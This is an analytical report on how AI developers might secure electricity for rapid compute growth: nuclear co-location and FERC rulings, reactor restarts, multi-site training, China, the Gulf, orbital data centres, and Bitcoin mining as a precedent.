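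Supplying a data centre directly from an existing nuclear plant can be quick because the reactor, its fuel supply and its staff are already in place. The data centre needs a short power line and its own transformers, but usually no new long-distance line. It still needs engineering studies, and in PJM's region the plant's owner must pay for them, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

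Putting a data centre next to a nuclear plant adds to the electricity supply only if the plant is new, enlarged or reopened. If an existing plant has been selling all its output to the grid and a data centre takes 1 GW of it, other customers have 1 GW less. Other plants then have to run for more hours, or somebody has to build a new one. A single developer gains as much from redirected power as from new power, but redirecting power leaves the country's total supply unchanged.

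### Amazon and Susquehanna

In March 2024 Talen Energy, which operates the Susquehanna nuclear plant, announced the sale of its neighbouring Cumulus data centre campus to Amazon. World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement* (2024) describes a 960 MW campus connected directly to the plant's two reactors. Talen also agreed to supply the campus with long-term power. An account of Talen's disclosures on the investor website TipRanks mentions network upgrades that would let the grid cope with losing 960 MW of supply.

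An existing agreement between the plant, PJM and the local utility, PPL, allowed 300 MW of co-located load. In June 2024 PJM asked FERC to approve an increase to 480 MW. National Law Review notes that this was the third set of co-location changes to the agreement, but the first to meet opposition.

FERC rejected the increase by two votes to one in its *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024), issued on 1 November. The majority ruled on the narrow ground that PJM had not shown why the project needed terms different from those in PJM's standard connection agreement. Energy Central's *FERC dumps PJM data center-nuclear plant co-location plan* reports that Commissioner Mark Christie said approval would set a precedent for similar deals, but stressed that the rejection was "without prejudice", so PJM could try again with better evidence.

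FERC's chairman, Willie Phillips, thought the project's novelty justified special terms. In his dissent, he called the rejection "a step backward for both electric reliability and national security". He would have approved the increase and required regular reports on how the arrangement worked, including who supplied backup power.

In June 2025, Talen and Amazon agreed to move away from direct supply. Under their new 17-year, $18 billion contract, Talen will sell Amazon up to 1,920 MW, twice the capacity of the Cumulus campus. According to Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*, PPL will deliver the power over the public grid to Amazon's data centres across Pennsylvania. The existing co-located supply will move to the same arrangement.

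The price looks fairly ordinary. Amazon would pay about $63 per megawatt-hour if it took the full 1,920 MW for all 17 years, or about $79 if deliveries rose steadily from zero to the full amount in 2032. The drawback is that the full supply could take seven years to arrive, even though both reactors are already running. The American Public Power Association reports that Talen expects to reach full volume no later than 2032, though possibly much sooner.

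### FERC's rules for PJM

Many other companies wanted similar deals. By November 2024, developers had asked PJM to study nearly 8.5 GW of co-located loads, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*. FERC opened a review in February 2025 and ruled on 18 December that PJM's tariff, its official set of rules and charges, was unjust and unreasonable because it lacked clear and consistent terms for co-located loads. FERC told PJM to let the suppliers of these loads choose among four kinds of grid service.

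| Service | What the grid provides |
|---|---|
| Network service | Enough power for the data centre's full demand |
| Interim service | Power that PJM can cut until the upgrades for full network service are complete |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed, guaranteed amount, with controls that stop the data centre taking more |
| Non-firm contract demand | An agreed amount that PJM can interrupt |

Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) illustrates firm contract demand with a 1,000 MW data centre beside a 900 MW plant. The data centre buys 100 MW of guaranteed service, and PJM plans lines and power plants for only that 100 MW. If the plant stops, the data centre has to get the other 900 MW elsewhere or switch off most of its chips. A reactor usually stops for several weeks every 18 to 24 months to refuel, so a data centre beside a single-reactor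 plant would regularly face this shortfall.

In April 2026 FERC approved several faster routes to grid connection for new plants that serve co-located loads. National Law Review's *FERC Provides Further Guidance on Co-Located Load Interconnection* explains that such a plant can, for example, ask to send the grid less than its full output, so that PJM studies only the upgrades needed for that smaller amount. The plant may also be able to start limited operation before the upgrades are complete.

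On 18 June, the day it opened its wider review of large-load rules, FERC upheld most of the December decision. But the rates and many of the terms for the new services were still disputed in a written hearing, so a developer could not yet calculate what co-location would cost. FERC also sent back parts of PJM's study process for more detail. In October, FERC rejected most of a related PJM plan to cut power to large loads that don't bring matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory.

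### Reliability and other people's bills

Reuters' *US energy regulator directs PJM to launch rules on AI connections* (2025) summarises the dispute over co-location. Supporters say it reduces the need for new transmission lines. Opponents say it leaves less electricity for the public, which can make the grid less reliable and raise bills.

The opponents' argument about supply applies to almost any new data centre, because a 960 MW site uses the same amount of electricity whether it draws from the grid or from the reactor next door. But a utility can make a grid customer wait until there is enough supply, whereas a co-located data centre can take power from an existing plant before anyone has built a replacement. PJM's auction for 2027–28 fell 6,600 MW short of its reliability target. If all 8.5 GW of the proposed co-located loads drew on existing plants and nobody built replacements, that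 shortfall would more than double.

The dispute over cost is mainly about who pays for the grid. PJM's old rules let a utility or other network customer subtract on-site generation from its demand before PJM calculated its transmission charges. A site that used 1,000 MW and generated 1,000 MW could therefore pay almost nothing for transmission, even if it relied on the grid whenever its own plant failed. In June FERC accepted a 50 MW limit on how much demand most customers can subtract this way at one location. Customers that agree to restrict what they take from the grid can choose the new services instead.

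If a plant switches from serving the grid to serving a co-located load, FERC also requires it to pay for any upgrades that PJM needs as a result. Commissioner Judy Chang wanted to go further and set a minimum charge for every large load that relies on the transmission system. Commissioner David Rosner emphasized getting large customers to build and pay for new generation.

Charges like these could settle most of the argument about fairness, but they would not shorten the wait for new power plants.

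### Existing reactors, uprates, restarts and new designs

American reactors have a combined capacity of just under 100 GW, almost all of which is already in use. Data centres that contract with existing reactors are therefore mostly taking power that would have gone to other customers. Other nuclear options add supply, but only small amounts are expected soon.

| Source | Capacity | Expected date | Adds supply? |
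|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reactors at Susquehanna, for Amazon | 1,920 MW | Full volume by 2032 | No |
| Uprates at Susquehanna | No target yet | No target yet | Yes |
| Palisades restart, Michigan | 805 MW | Contract to sell power by 1 March 2027 | Yes |
| Crane restart, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | 2027 | Yes |
| Duane Arnold restart, Iowa | 615 MW | First quarter of 2029 | Yes |
| New microreactors | 1–20 MW each | First long runs planned for 2027 | Yes |

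An uprate raises the maximum power of an existing reactor, for instance by changing its fuel or replacing its turbines and pumps. Talen and Amazon intend to pursue uprates at Susquehanna. A 5% increase there would add about 125 MW, and the same increase at every American reactor would add nearly 5 GW. However, owners would need approval for each reactor and would often do the work while it was shut down for refuelling.

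Restarts are further along. To restart a closed reactor, the owner must restore its operating licence, repair the equipment and make any upgrades the licence requires, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes in *Duane Arnold Energy Center*. The NRC inspects the work as it proceeds.

Palisades, which closed in 2022, will probably be the first American reactor to return from decommissioning. Its owner, Holtec, originally planned to generate power in autumn 2025. Inspectors then found cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes, and in September 2026 a fuel assembly tipped over inside the reactor, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026). Engineers took two weeks to design and build a machine to retrieve it, and the whole recovery took about a month.

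WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026) reports that in late October the energy secretary, Chris Wright, predicted Palisades would restart within weeks. On 30 November the fuel was in place but the reactor was still cold. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) lists the remaining steps, including safety tests, heating the reactor, starting the chain reaction and connecting to the grid. Holtec could still meet its March commitment, but it has little time to fix another fault.

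The restart of Crane, formerly Three Mile Island unit 1, has gone more smoothly. Its owner, Constellation, announced the restart in 2024 and told World Nuclear News that the project was ahead of schedule (*NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Both Constellation and NRC staff expected the approvals around May 2027 (WPSU, *Three Mile Island reactor restart progresses through environmental review, public comments*, 2026). Crane also needed the right to feed the grid again, and FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026).

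The NRC plans to issue its licensing decisions on the Duane Arnold nuclear plant before January 2028, more than a year before the owner's target restart date, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares Duane Arnold restart progress at public hearing* (2026). Google has agreed to buy power from the plant for 25 years. The electricity will go to the regional grid, according to Google's statement in World Nuclear News' *Duane Arnold restart underpins NextEra Energy and Google collaboration*, so the restart would add supply without co-locating a data centre with the plant.

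New reactors had a surprisingly good year in 2026. Most of the activity was in microreactors, the smallest type of small modular reactor, which companies hope to build largely in factories. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counts seven new designs that reached criticality, meaning a self-sustaining chain reaction. Some did so less than a year after construction began. Oklo (2026) confirms that its Groves-1 test reactor in Texas was one of the seven.

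These were physics tests, though, and a reactor can be critical while producing almost no power. Antares, one of the developers, plans to run its next reactor at full electrical power for six months in 2027. The private test reactors also operate under Energy Department authorisation rather than the NRC licence that a commercial plant normally needs. The reactors are also small, so supplying 1 GW would take 50 of Last Energy's 20 MW reactors or 1,000 of Radiant's 1 MW ones.

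The connection queue can also delay new reactors that feed the grid. Oklo complained to FERC that its 750 MW project in Virginia, which combines several technologies, would be delayed by at least 18 months if it missed PJM's current round of studies. FERC rejected the complaint in September (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project to PJM’s interconnection study*).

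### Nuclear power after two, five and ten years

If automated AI research began in 2027, the three restarts could add about 2.3 GW within two years, provided Duane Arnold stayed on schedule. That is less than half the gas generation that data centres might add in 2027 alone, and some of the restarts' power already has buyers. Further restarts would probably come too late, because the present ones are taking roughly three to five years and owners have already begun to dismantle most other closed reactors.

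Existing reactors are the only nuclear source that could give one developer several gigawatts within two years. A little more than three plants the size of Susquehanna would supply the 8 GW that a 2 GW developer would need for ten times the compute. The reactors and their power lines already exist, so the main obstacles would be rules, contracts and the customers who would lose the power. A government that treated AI as a matter of national security, as Phillips did in his dissent, might be willing to override these obstacles. It would then have to replace the 8 GW or accept a higher risk of blackouts.

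After five years, uprates and a few more restarts could add several gigawatts, and the first commercial small reactors might be running. Large numbers of new reactors are more plausible after ten years, if the 2027 tests go well and companies build the factories. But by then better chips could deliver ten times the compute on less power than AI uses today, so new reactors would matter mostly for an increase in compute closer to a hundredfold.

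## Spreading computing across sites, countries and orbit

Power shortages are local, and many last only a few hours at a time. The grid operator PJM could not buy enough capacity for its peaks in 2025, yet the Rock Springs gas plant in Maryland, which is in its region, generates about 2% of what it could in a year. A data centre next to such a plant could use the idle capacity most of the time, but no plant like this could support a campus of several gigawatts. A developer that needed that much power would have to spread its computing over many sites, or look for power abroad or in orbit.

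### One training run over 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) sets out a plan for a 10 GW training run powered by the spare capacity of 23 gas plants in the eastern United States. Each plant has roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare, and 4,800 km of optical fibre would connect the data centres beside the plants.

Every site would hold a copy of the model and process its own share of each batch of training data. It would use that share to calculate a gradient, a list of small changes to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The sites would then combine their gradients, update all the copies and start the next batch. Only the gradients would have to travel between sites.

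Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters, far larger than any whose size is public. Finishing in 100 days would take about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. To keep the delay below 5%, the sites must exchange gradients in about a quarter of a second. The time needed is

exchange time = distance × delay per km + (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ bandwidth

Light takes 5 microseconds to cover a kilometre of fibre, so the distance adds 0.024 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter and 6 petabits per second, sending the data takes 0.19 seconds. The total delay is just under 0.22 seconds, and the run would take at most five days longer than on a single campus.

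Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Yet Epoch AI estimates the network's cost at only $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and another $150 billion for the servers.

Companies have already done this on a smaller scale. Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of a model that one developer trained across many sites.

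Developers still prefer large campuses. Long links add points of failure, and laying fibre across several states requires many permits. A future training method might also need more communication between chips than links between distant sites can carry. Epoch AI expects companies to build the biggest sites they can get power for, and to link distant ones mainly for runs above 10 GW.

The plan's weak point is its power supply. Epoch AI concedes that these particular plants probably couldn't provide so much capacity. Most are in the region run by the grid operator PJM, which needs them at peak times, so the data centres would have to draw less power from the grid then. Plants that rarely run may also lack the fuel contracts and air permits to run all year.

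Smaller sites are easier for utilities to accept, because if an AI company went bankrupt, a utility could find a new customer for 400 MW much more easily than for 5 GW. But 23 sites need 23 substations and 23 sets of local approvals, and the approvals may be getting harder to obtain. Saxena (2026) reports in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* that voters in ten states backed restrictions on data centres on 3 November.

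Some groups train models over the ordinary internet, using computers that many people contribute. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second would need more than seven months to send one gradient of Epoch AI's hypothetical model. Compression can greatly shrink the data, and these projects are growing about 20-fold a year. But Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that they are unlikely to gather as much compute as leading developers this decade.

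### Why research is easier to split

A single training run is the hardest workload to split across sites. Experiments take up much more of a laboratory's compute, and they are largely separate jobs, so a developer can run each one wherever chips are free and send back only the results. Even the smallest site in Epoch AI's plan, at about 300 MW, could host an experiment twice the size of the largest training runs of mid-2025.

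Copies of a model working as AI researchers are even easier to spread out. Each copy needs only a small group of chips close together, and the copies can exchange text and code over ordinary connections. The developer has to send the model to each site only once per version. Sending even the 72-trillion-parameter model over a 10-gigabit business line would take about 32 hours.

Much of modern training also splits well across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Distant sites can generate the attempts, send them to a central site and periodically receive an updated model.

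An intelligence explosion could therefore use scattered power better than Epoch AI's 10 GW example suggests, except for experiments close in size to the largest runs. If those runs grew to several gigawatts, testing ideas at full scale would again require a huge campus or a very fast network.

### China's power and its shortage of chips

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026). The United States added about 50 GW, including batteries, according to its Energy Information Administration.

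Capacity exaggerates how much power China gained, because most of the new capacity was solar and wind. The Gansu provincial government's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* reports that Chinese plants ran for the equivalent of 3,119 hours at full power in 2025, or 36% of the year, a share known as the capacity factor. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of capacity but 22% of output, according to China's State Council. A gigawatt of wind or solar produced about a third as much electricity as a gigawatt of everything else, though many of the panels had been running for only part of the year.

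| Added in China in 2025 | Capacity | Assumed capacity factor | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | 13% | 41 GW |
| Wind | 119 GW | 25% | 30 GW |
| Coal and gas | 93 GW | 50% | 47 GW |

The capacity factors in the table are rough assumptions. On these figures, one year's additions could supply nearly 120 GW on average, about four times what all the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025. If the American additions ran at a capacity factor of 40%, which is generous, they would supply 20 GW.

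Factories, vehicles and households will use much of China's new electricity, but the country can move power to where it is needed. S&P Global counts 46 ultra-high-voltage lines in operation and 370 GW of transmission capacity between provinces. Some Chinese lines carry more than 10 GW, while Epoch AI estimates that the highest-capacity American corridors can carry at most 6 to 7 GW over long distances.

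China lacks advanced chips. American export rules restrict sales of the best ones, and Chinese manufacturers cannot yet match them in quality or number. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. One site is weak evidence about a whole country, but it shows that a large power supply does not guarantee much computing capacity.

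An American developer can't solve its power problem by shipping its chips to China, because export rules forbid it. A Chinese developer would probably run out of chips well before it ran out of power. It could use less efficient chips, because it has the extra electricity to run them, but it would still need enough of them. If Chinese chip production caught up, electricity would limit an intelligence explosion there much less than one in the United States.

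### The Gulf states

The Gulf states have plentiful gas and sunshine, and their governments can approve large projects quickly. Developers have planned a campus of up to 5 GW in Abu Dhabi, including a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI and its partners. Expanding much further would require new power plants, and the Gulf buys its gas turbines from the same few manufacturers as everyone else. American developers also need their government's permission to export advanced chips there.

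The 2026 war in Iran made the Gulf a riskier place for data centres, because they and the power plants that serve them are within range of Iranian missiles and drones. A company might accept that risk for computing that serves local customers, but it would have more reason to hesitate over research that must not be interrupted.

### Data centres in orbit

A satellite needs no grid connection. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, its solar panels receive almost constant sunlight and produce three to five times as much energy as they would at a good site on the ground, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026).

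On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data centre satellites, in a constellation called Starmind. The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre* reports that Elon Musk has promised a first launch in the last quarter of 2027 and a larger rollout in 2028, though SpaceX has until November 2033 under the licence to put its first Starmind satellite into operation. Nvidia is designing the computing hardware with SpaceX (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). Google has booked a launch on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket for its own project, Suncatcher (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

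Companies have flown only small systems so far. The startup Starcloud launched a 60 kg satellite with one Nvidia H100 in 2025, and Google ran a processor in orbit in October 2026. A Chinese constellation of 12 satellites has run a language model from Alibaba.

Cooling is the best-known difficulty. Space has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it from large panels. The heat a panel can shed rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Forethought thinks today's chips could use coolant at up to about 60°C. At that temperature, a perfect radiator sheds roughly 700 watts per square metre from each side.

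Each Starmind satellite would have 110 square metres of double-sided radiators and up to 250 kW of solar power, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. At 60°C the radiators could shed only about 150 kW, so the satellite would have to run hotter or use much less than its peak power. The more cautious base case in Turyshev's *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) needs 2,500 square metres of radiator per megawatt of computing, or 625 square metres for a 250 kW satellite.

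Larger radiators are possible, but they add mass. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates that an orbital data centre would weigh 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt of computing. At 40 kg per kilowatt, it could match the infrastructure cost of a data centre on the ground only if building and launching the satellites together cost less than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. The public price of a dedicated Falcon 9 launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit.

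Forethought thinks computing in orbit could cost about as much as computing on the grid if launch costs fall to about $100 per kilogram, which SpaceX could reach by flying each of its new Starship rockets around ten times. Building and running a gigawatt of computing for five years would then cost $35 billion in orbit, compared with $37.6 billion on the grid. The consulting firm BCG doubts that orbit will compete on cost. It puts the present premium at 2.5 to 3 times, which a developer desperate for power might still pay.

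But money would not immediately buy enough rockets. At 40 kg per kilowatt, 1 GW of orbital computing would weigh 40,000 tonnes, or about 270 Starship flights carrying 150 tonnes each. An extra 8 GW for a single developer would take more than 2,100 flights. Starship had flown 11 times by early 2026, and Forethought reports that federal site approvals allow 145 launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt. Other rockets would help little. Saxena reports that a Vulcan rocket failed on 15 November and that Falcon 9 launches from Florida had paused for at least six weeks.

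Chip failures also matter more in orbit than on the ground, where technicians can replace failed chips. A dead chip in orbit wastes the panels and radiators that support it. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, which leaves 62% working after five years. These failures would matter less in a short intelligence explosion, because most of the chips would still be working.

Slow connections limit what the satellites could do. Google hopes for 1 to 2 terabits per second between neighbouring satellites, thousands of times less than the links in Epoch AI's 23-site plan would carry. A 250 kW satellite could power about 100 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, enough for AI researchers and small experiments but not for a large training run.

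Forethought thinks orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's compute before 2030, assuming AI does not transform the economy first. In its fastest scenario, up to 100 GW of orbital compute is operating by the end of 2030, which would require more than 10,000 launches in a single year.

### What a developer could gain by moving

For the next few years, spreading computing over many sites in the United States and friendly countries looks much more useful than putting it in orbit. A developer with 2 GW that wanted 8 GW more could look for 16 sites of 500 MW instead of one or two very large ones. It would still need the same total power, chips and transformers, but it could apply for all the grid connections at once, and would lose only a sixteenth of the new capacity if one application were refused.

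Kathryn Burke of Marsh expects 40–50% of data centre projects to get power on time. At that rate, six to eight of the 16 sites would be ready within about two years, with a combined 3 to 4 GW. Added to the developer's original 2 GW, and with better chips in the new sites, that could roughly triple or quadruple its compute.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the developer can find 16 suitable sites and that delays at those sites are independent. A transformer shortage or a statewide pause like the one in Texas would delay many of them at once. Several rival developers would also be looking for the same sites.

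## Bitcoin mining as a precedent for fast growth in demand

Bitcoin miners already spread their computing over many sites and locate it where power is cheap. Their electricity demand has grown from a few hundred megawatts to more than 20 GW in under a decade, so mining is useful evidence of how quickly computing operators can secure power.

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users keep a shared record of transactions. Miners compete to add each new block to that record. Their machines try numbers in a formula until one gives a result the network accepts, and the first miner to succeed earns new coins. The network adjusts the difficulty so that somebody succeeds about every ten minutes, however many machines are running. Adding machines therefore wins a miner a larger share of the new coins but doesn't increase the total. When the coin's price rises, miners can afford more electricity. The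 Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) gives the reward as 3.125 bitcoins per block and the price in early March 2026 as about $71,000. At that price, a day's new coins would pay for about 27 GW of continuous power at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Miners also have to pay for machines and staff, so they can't profitably use quite that much for long.

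### Demand since 2016

Nobody meters the whole Bitcoin network, so its electricity use has to be estimated. The main estimate is the Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index, from a research centre at the University of Cambridge. It multiplies the network's total computing rate, which is fairly well known, by the energy each calculation takes and an allowance for cooling. The estimate is uncertain because the energy per calculation depends on which machines miners use, and that is not known precisely.

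According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, the lower bound on Bitcoin mining's power demand assumes that all miners use the most efficient machine on the market, and the upper bound assumes that they all use the least efficient one that still makes a profit. The best guess assumes a mix of profitable machines, weighted towards newer ones, and electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the end of January 2024, the best guess was 19.0 GW, with bounds of 9.1 and 44.0 GW.

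The best guess is probably much more accurate than that range suggests. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed 49 companies with 48% of the network's computing power. Data on their machines implied worldwide use of 138 TWh a year in June 2024, close to the index's 137 TWh. But the index has been wrong before. *Bitcoin electricity consumption* (Neumueller, 2023) cut its estimate for 2021 from 104 to 89 TWh because the old method gave too much weight to old machines.

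| Date | Average demand |
|---|---|
| End of 2016 | at least 0.2 GW |
| End of 2017 | about 1.4 GW |
| End of 2018 | about 4 GW |
| July 2019 | 7.5 GW |
| 2021 | 10.2 GW |
| 2022 | 10.9 GW |
| 2023 | 13.7 GW |
| March 2024 | 20.5 GW |
| June 2024 | 15.7 GW |
| December 2024 | 20.9 GW |
| December 2025 | 21.7 GW |

The first three rows are rough estimates that exclude cooling and assume every machine used as much power per calculation as the Antminer S9, a leading model of 2016. The 2019 figure is the index's reading at launch, as reported in Bitcoin Magazine's *The Cost of Sound Money*. The rows from 2021 to 2024 are the index's yearly or annualised totals, converted to gigawatts.

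Demand rose fastest between 2023 and early 2024. It averaged 12.9 GW from January to mid-August 2023 and peaked at 20.5 GW in March 2024. The increase was 7.6 GW in about 11 months, or roughly 8 GW a year.

In April 2024 the reward for each block halved, as it does about every four years, and by the end of June mining's electricity demand had fallen by nearly 5 GW. Demand was back above its March peak by December, but for this recovery miners could switch on machines at sites that already had a grid connection.

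The latest figure comes from preliminary results of Cambridge's next survey, reported in The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. The 38% is the rise since June 2024, when demand was unusually low. Demand grew by only about 6% in the 21 months after March 2024.

### China's ban in 2021

China banned Bitcoin mining in May 2021, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). The network's computing power fell as sites in China, one of the main mining locations, shut down, but by the end of 2021, about seven months after the ban, it was 18% higher than at the start of the year.

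Many of the miners went to the United States. Its share of the network rose from 3.4% in January 2020 to 37.8% in January 2022, which implies that American mining grew from about 0.3 GW to 4 GW, or nearly 2 GW a year. Kazakhstan had 13% by December 2021. China still had 21%, because some miners reportedly continued illegally. These shares are approximate because they depend on the internet addresses of mining machines.

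The recovery was smaller in gigawatts than in computing power. Neumueller describes a shortage of sites after the ban so severe that even the newest machines sat in warehouses. Miners with limited space had a strong incentive to replace old machines with better ones, which raises computing power without needing more electricity. Average demand rose by only 0.7 GW between 2021 and 2022, though low profits in 2022 also limited the increase.

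In 2021, Bitcoin mining was exceptionally profitable and companies had machines ready to run, but they could not find enough places to plug them in. This is the part of Bitcoin's history that most resembles today's shortage of power for AI.

### American mines and the Texas grid

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) had identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country by early 2024. The EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) puts the combined maximum demand of 101 of them at 10,275 MW. The agency estimates that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity in 2023. It planned a compulsory survey to narrow the range, but withdrew it after mining companies sued.

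Texas became one of the main centres of Bitcoin mining. Two of its largest mines are on the site of a former aluminium smelter in Rockdale, and each can draw up to 500 MW. At one point developers had asked ERCOT to connect 41 GW of new mines, about three times the power used by all Bitcoin miners worldwide in 2023. By December 2025 the queue held only about 20 GW of mines. In 2024 the EIA expected the largest flexible customers in Texas, mines and data centres together, to use 54 TWh in 2025, an average of about 6 GW.

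Bitcoin miners in Texas can make money by switching off. A company that has bought its power in advance at a fixed price can sell it back when the market price rises. Suppose a 100 MW mine earns $151 from each megawatt-hour it uses, and the market price reaches $1,000 per megawatt-hour for an hour. Mining would bring in about $15,000, and selling the power would bring in $100,000. The Congressional Research Service explains that miners can also avoid fees based on their use at peak times, and that some receive payments just for offering to cut their demand. Critics object that miners collect this money when heatwaves and winter storms are raising costs for everyone else.

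The mining companies in Cambridge's survey reported giving up 888 GWh of electricity in 2023. They had 7.3 GW of capacity in mid-2024, so this was equivalent to about 120 hours of complete shutdown, or 1.4% of the year. Norris and his colleagues at Duke found that the American grid could serve 126 GW of new load if that load gave up 1% of its yearly energy. Mining shows that companies can run large computing sites while giving up that much, at least if their work is easy to interrupt.

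### How AI data centres differ from mines

| Feature | Bitcoin mine | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sites | about 500 MW | about 1,000 MW |
| Capital cost per MW | $0.24–1.2 million | about $40 million with chips, $9 million without |
| Revenue per MWh, end of 2024 | $80–151 | $1,600–4,000 |
| Interruptions | Stops at any time | Research can pause, customers often can't wait |
| Network | Small amounts of data | Very fast links between chips |
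| Buildings | Containers or simple sheds | Advanced cooling and backup power |

Most of these differences make AI harder to power. Mining needs so little data transfer that a hundred small sites can do the work of one large one. AI developers can split much of their research across sites, but not their largest training runs. Mining companies can stack their machines in containers, set them up quickly and move them if power gets too expensive. An AI data centre needs a permanent building, and its owner will not want to leave chips worth tens of millions of dollars per megawatt idle while a utility finishes a power line.

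AI companies can pay more for electricity than Bitcoin miners can. Electricity makes up more than 80% of miners' cash operating costs, and the median company in Cambridge's survey paid $45 per megawatt-hour. At the end of 2024, a miner with average machines would have lost money on power that cost more than about $80 per megawatt-hour. Solar panels with enough batteries to run all night are too expensive for such a miner, at roughly $145, and generators leave little margin if gas prices rise. An AI company can afford both, as well as batteries to cover the hours when the grid is short of power.

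The same difference affects how miners and AI companies respond to a power shortage. Miners switch off voluntarily when electricity gets too expensive. AI companies would do the same only if the market price reached thousands of dollars per megawatt-hour, so grid operators need contracts or direct control to make AI data centres flexible.

Bitcoin miners can set up almost anywhere and tolerate interruptions, but they still get more than 90% of their electricity from the grid. About a quarter of the companies in Cambridge's survey used some off-grid power, and it provided only 8% of the surveyed companies' electricity, or about 1.2 GW if the rest of the network is similar. Miners are better known for using power that nobody else wants, such as gas that oil producers would otherwise burn off. They have also revived idle power plants. The EIA tracked five small plants in Montana, New York and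 Pennsylvania whose combined output rose sharply after miners arrived in 2021. AI developers plan to rely far more on their own generation than miners have, so mining offers little evidence about whether that will work on a large scale.

### Turning mines into AI data centres

Bitcoin miners also have land with a working grid connection, which AI companies now want and can easily outbid them for. Landlords that host AI chips earn $120 to $400 per megawatt-hour, more than most miners earn from coins, and they don't have to buy the chips.

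Core Scientific, an American Bitcoin mining company, agreed to provide about 500 MW for the AI cloud company CoreWeave. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports that the deal should bring in $8.7 billion over 12 years. Hut 8, Iris Energy and Bit Digital are also moving into AI.

So far, though, most miners have converted little or nothing to AI. In mid-2024, AI and similar work used less than 0.5% of the capacity in Cambridge's survey, or about 34 MW. In the newer survey, about 10% of companies had given some of their power to AI. More than 40% of the rest were definitely exploring it, but Neumueller told an energy investors' forum in Dallas that intent to look into AI is not a commitment to deploy it.

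Cambridge's 2025 report claims that companies can often adapt a mine for AI far faster than they could build a new data centre, but gives no conversion times to support this. It also says that conversion isn't feasible for many miners. They would have to install liquid cooling, fast networks and backup systems, and might need new approvals for power and land. A miner avoids the wait for a grid connection but still has to build most of a data centre. Some of the time saved could be lost if the utility agreed to the connection only because the mine could switch off at short notice.

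If AI companies took over every American mine that the EIA measured, they would gain about 10 GW. A developer with 2 GW would need less than that, an extra 8 GW, to get ten times the compute in two years. But the mines average only about 100 MW each, so the developer would need about 80 of them, and rivals would be bidding for the same sites. The miners could also sell their grid connections only once, so any further power would have to come from somewhere else.

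### How many gigawatts a year

From 2016 to 2025, Bitcoin's electricity demand grew by a little more than 2 GW a year on average. In its fastest year it grew by about 8 GW worldwide. In the United States, miners added around 2 to 2.5 GW a year between 2020 and early 2024.

AI has probably already grown faster than that. The IEA found that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If their capacity grew at the same rate and ended the year at Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW, companies added about 10 GW in 2025. AI's own record is therefore better evidence than Bitcoin's about growth of up to 10 GW a year.

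Neither record shows that companies could add hundreds of gigawatts in a year. Increasing the world's AI compute tenfold within two years would take at least 60 GW of new power a year even with better chips, about eight times Bitcoin's fastest growth. Miners also grew by using spare capacity, such as the smelter site in Rockdale and the idle plants in Montana and New York. The first few gigawatts of spare capacity are much easier to find than the next hundred. Miners could also fill new sites cheaply, because a gigawatt of mining machines costs at most about $1.2 billion. Buying and housing 100 GW of AI chips would cost about $4 trillion, roughly ten times what five large technology companies spent on all their capital projects in 2025.

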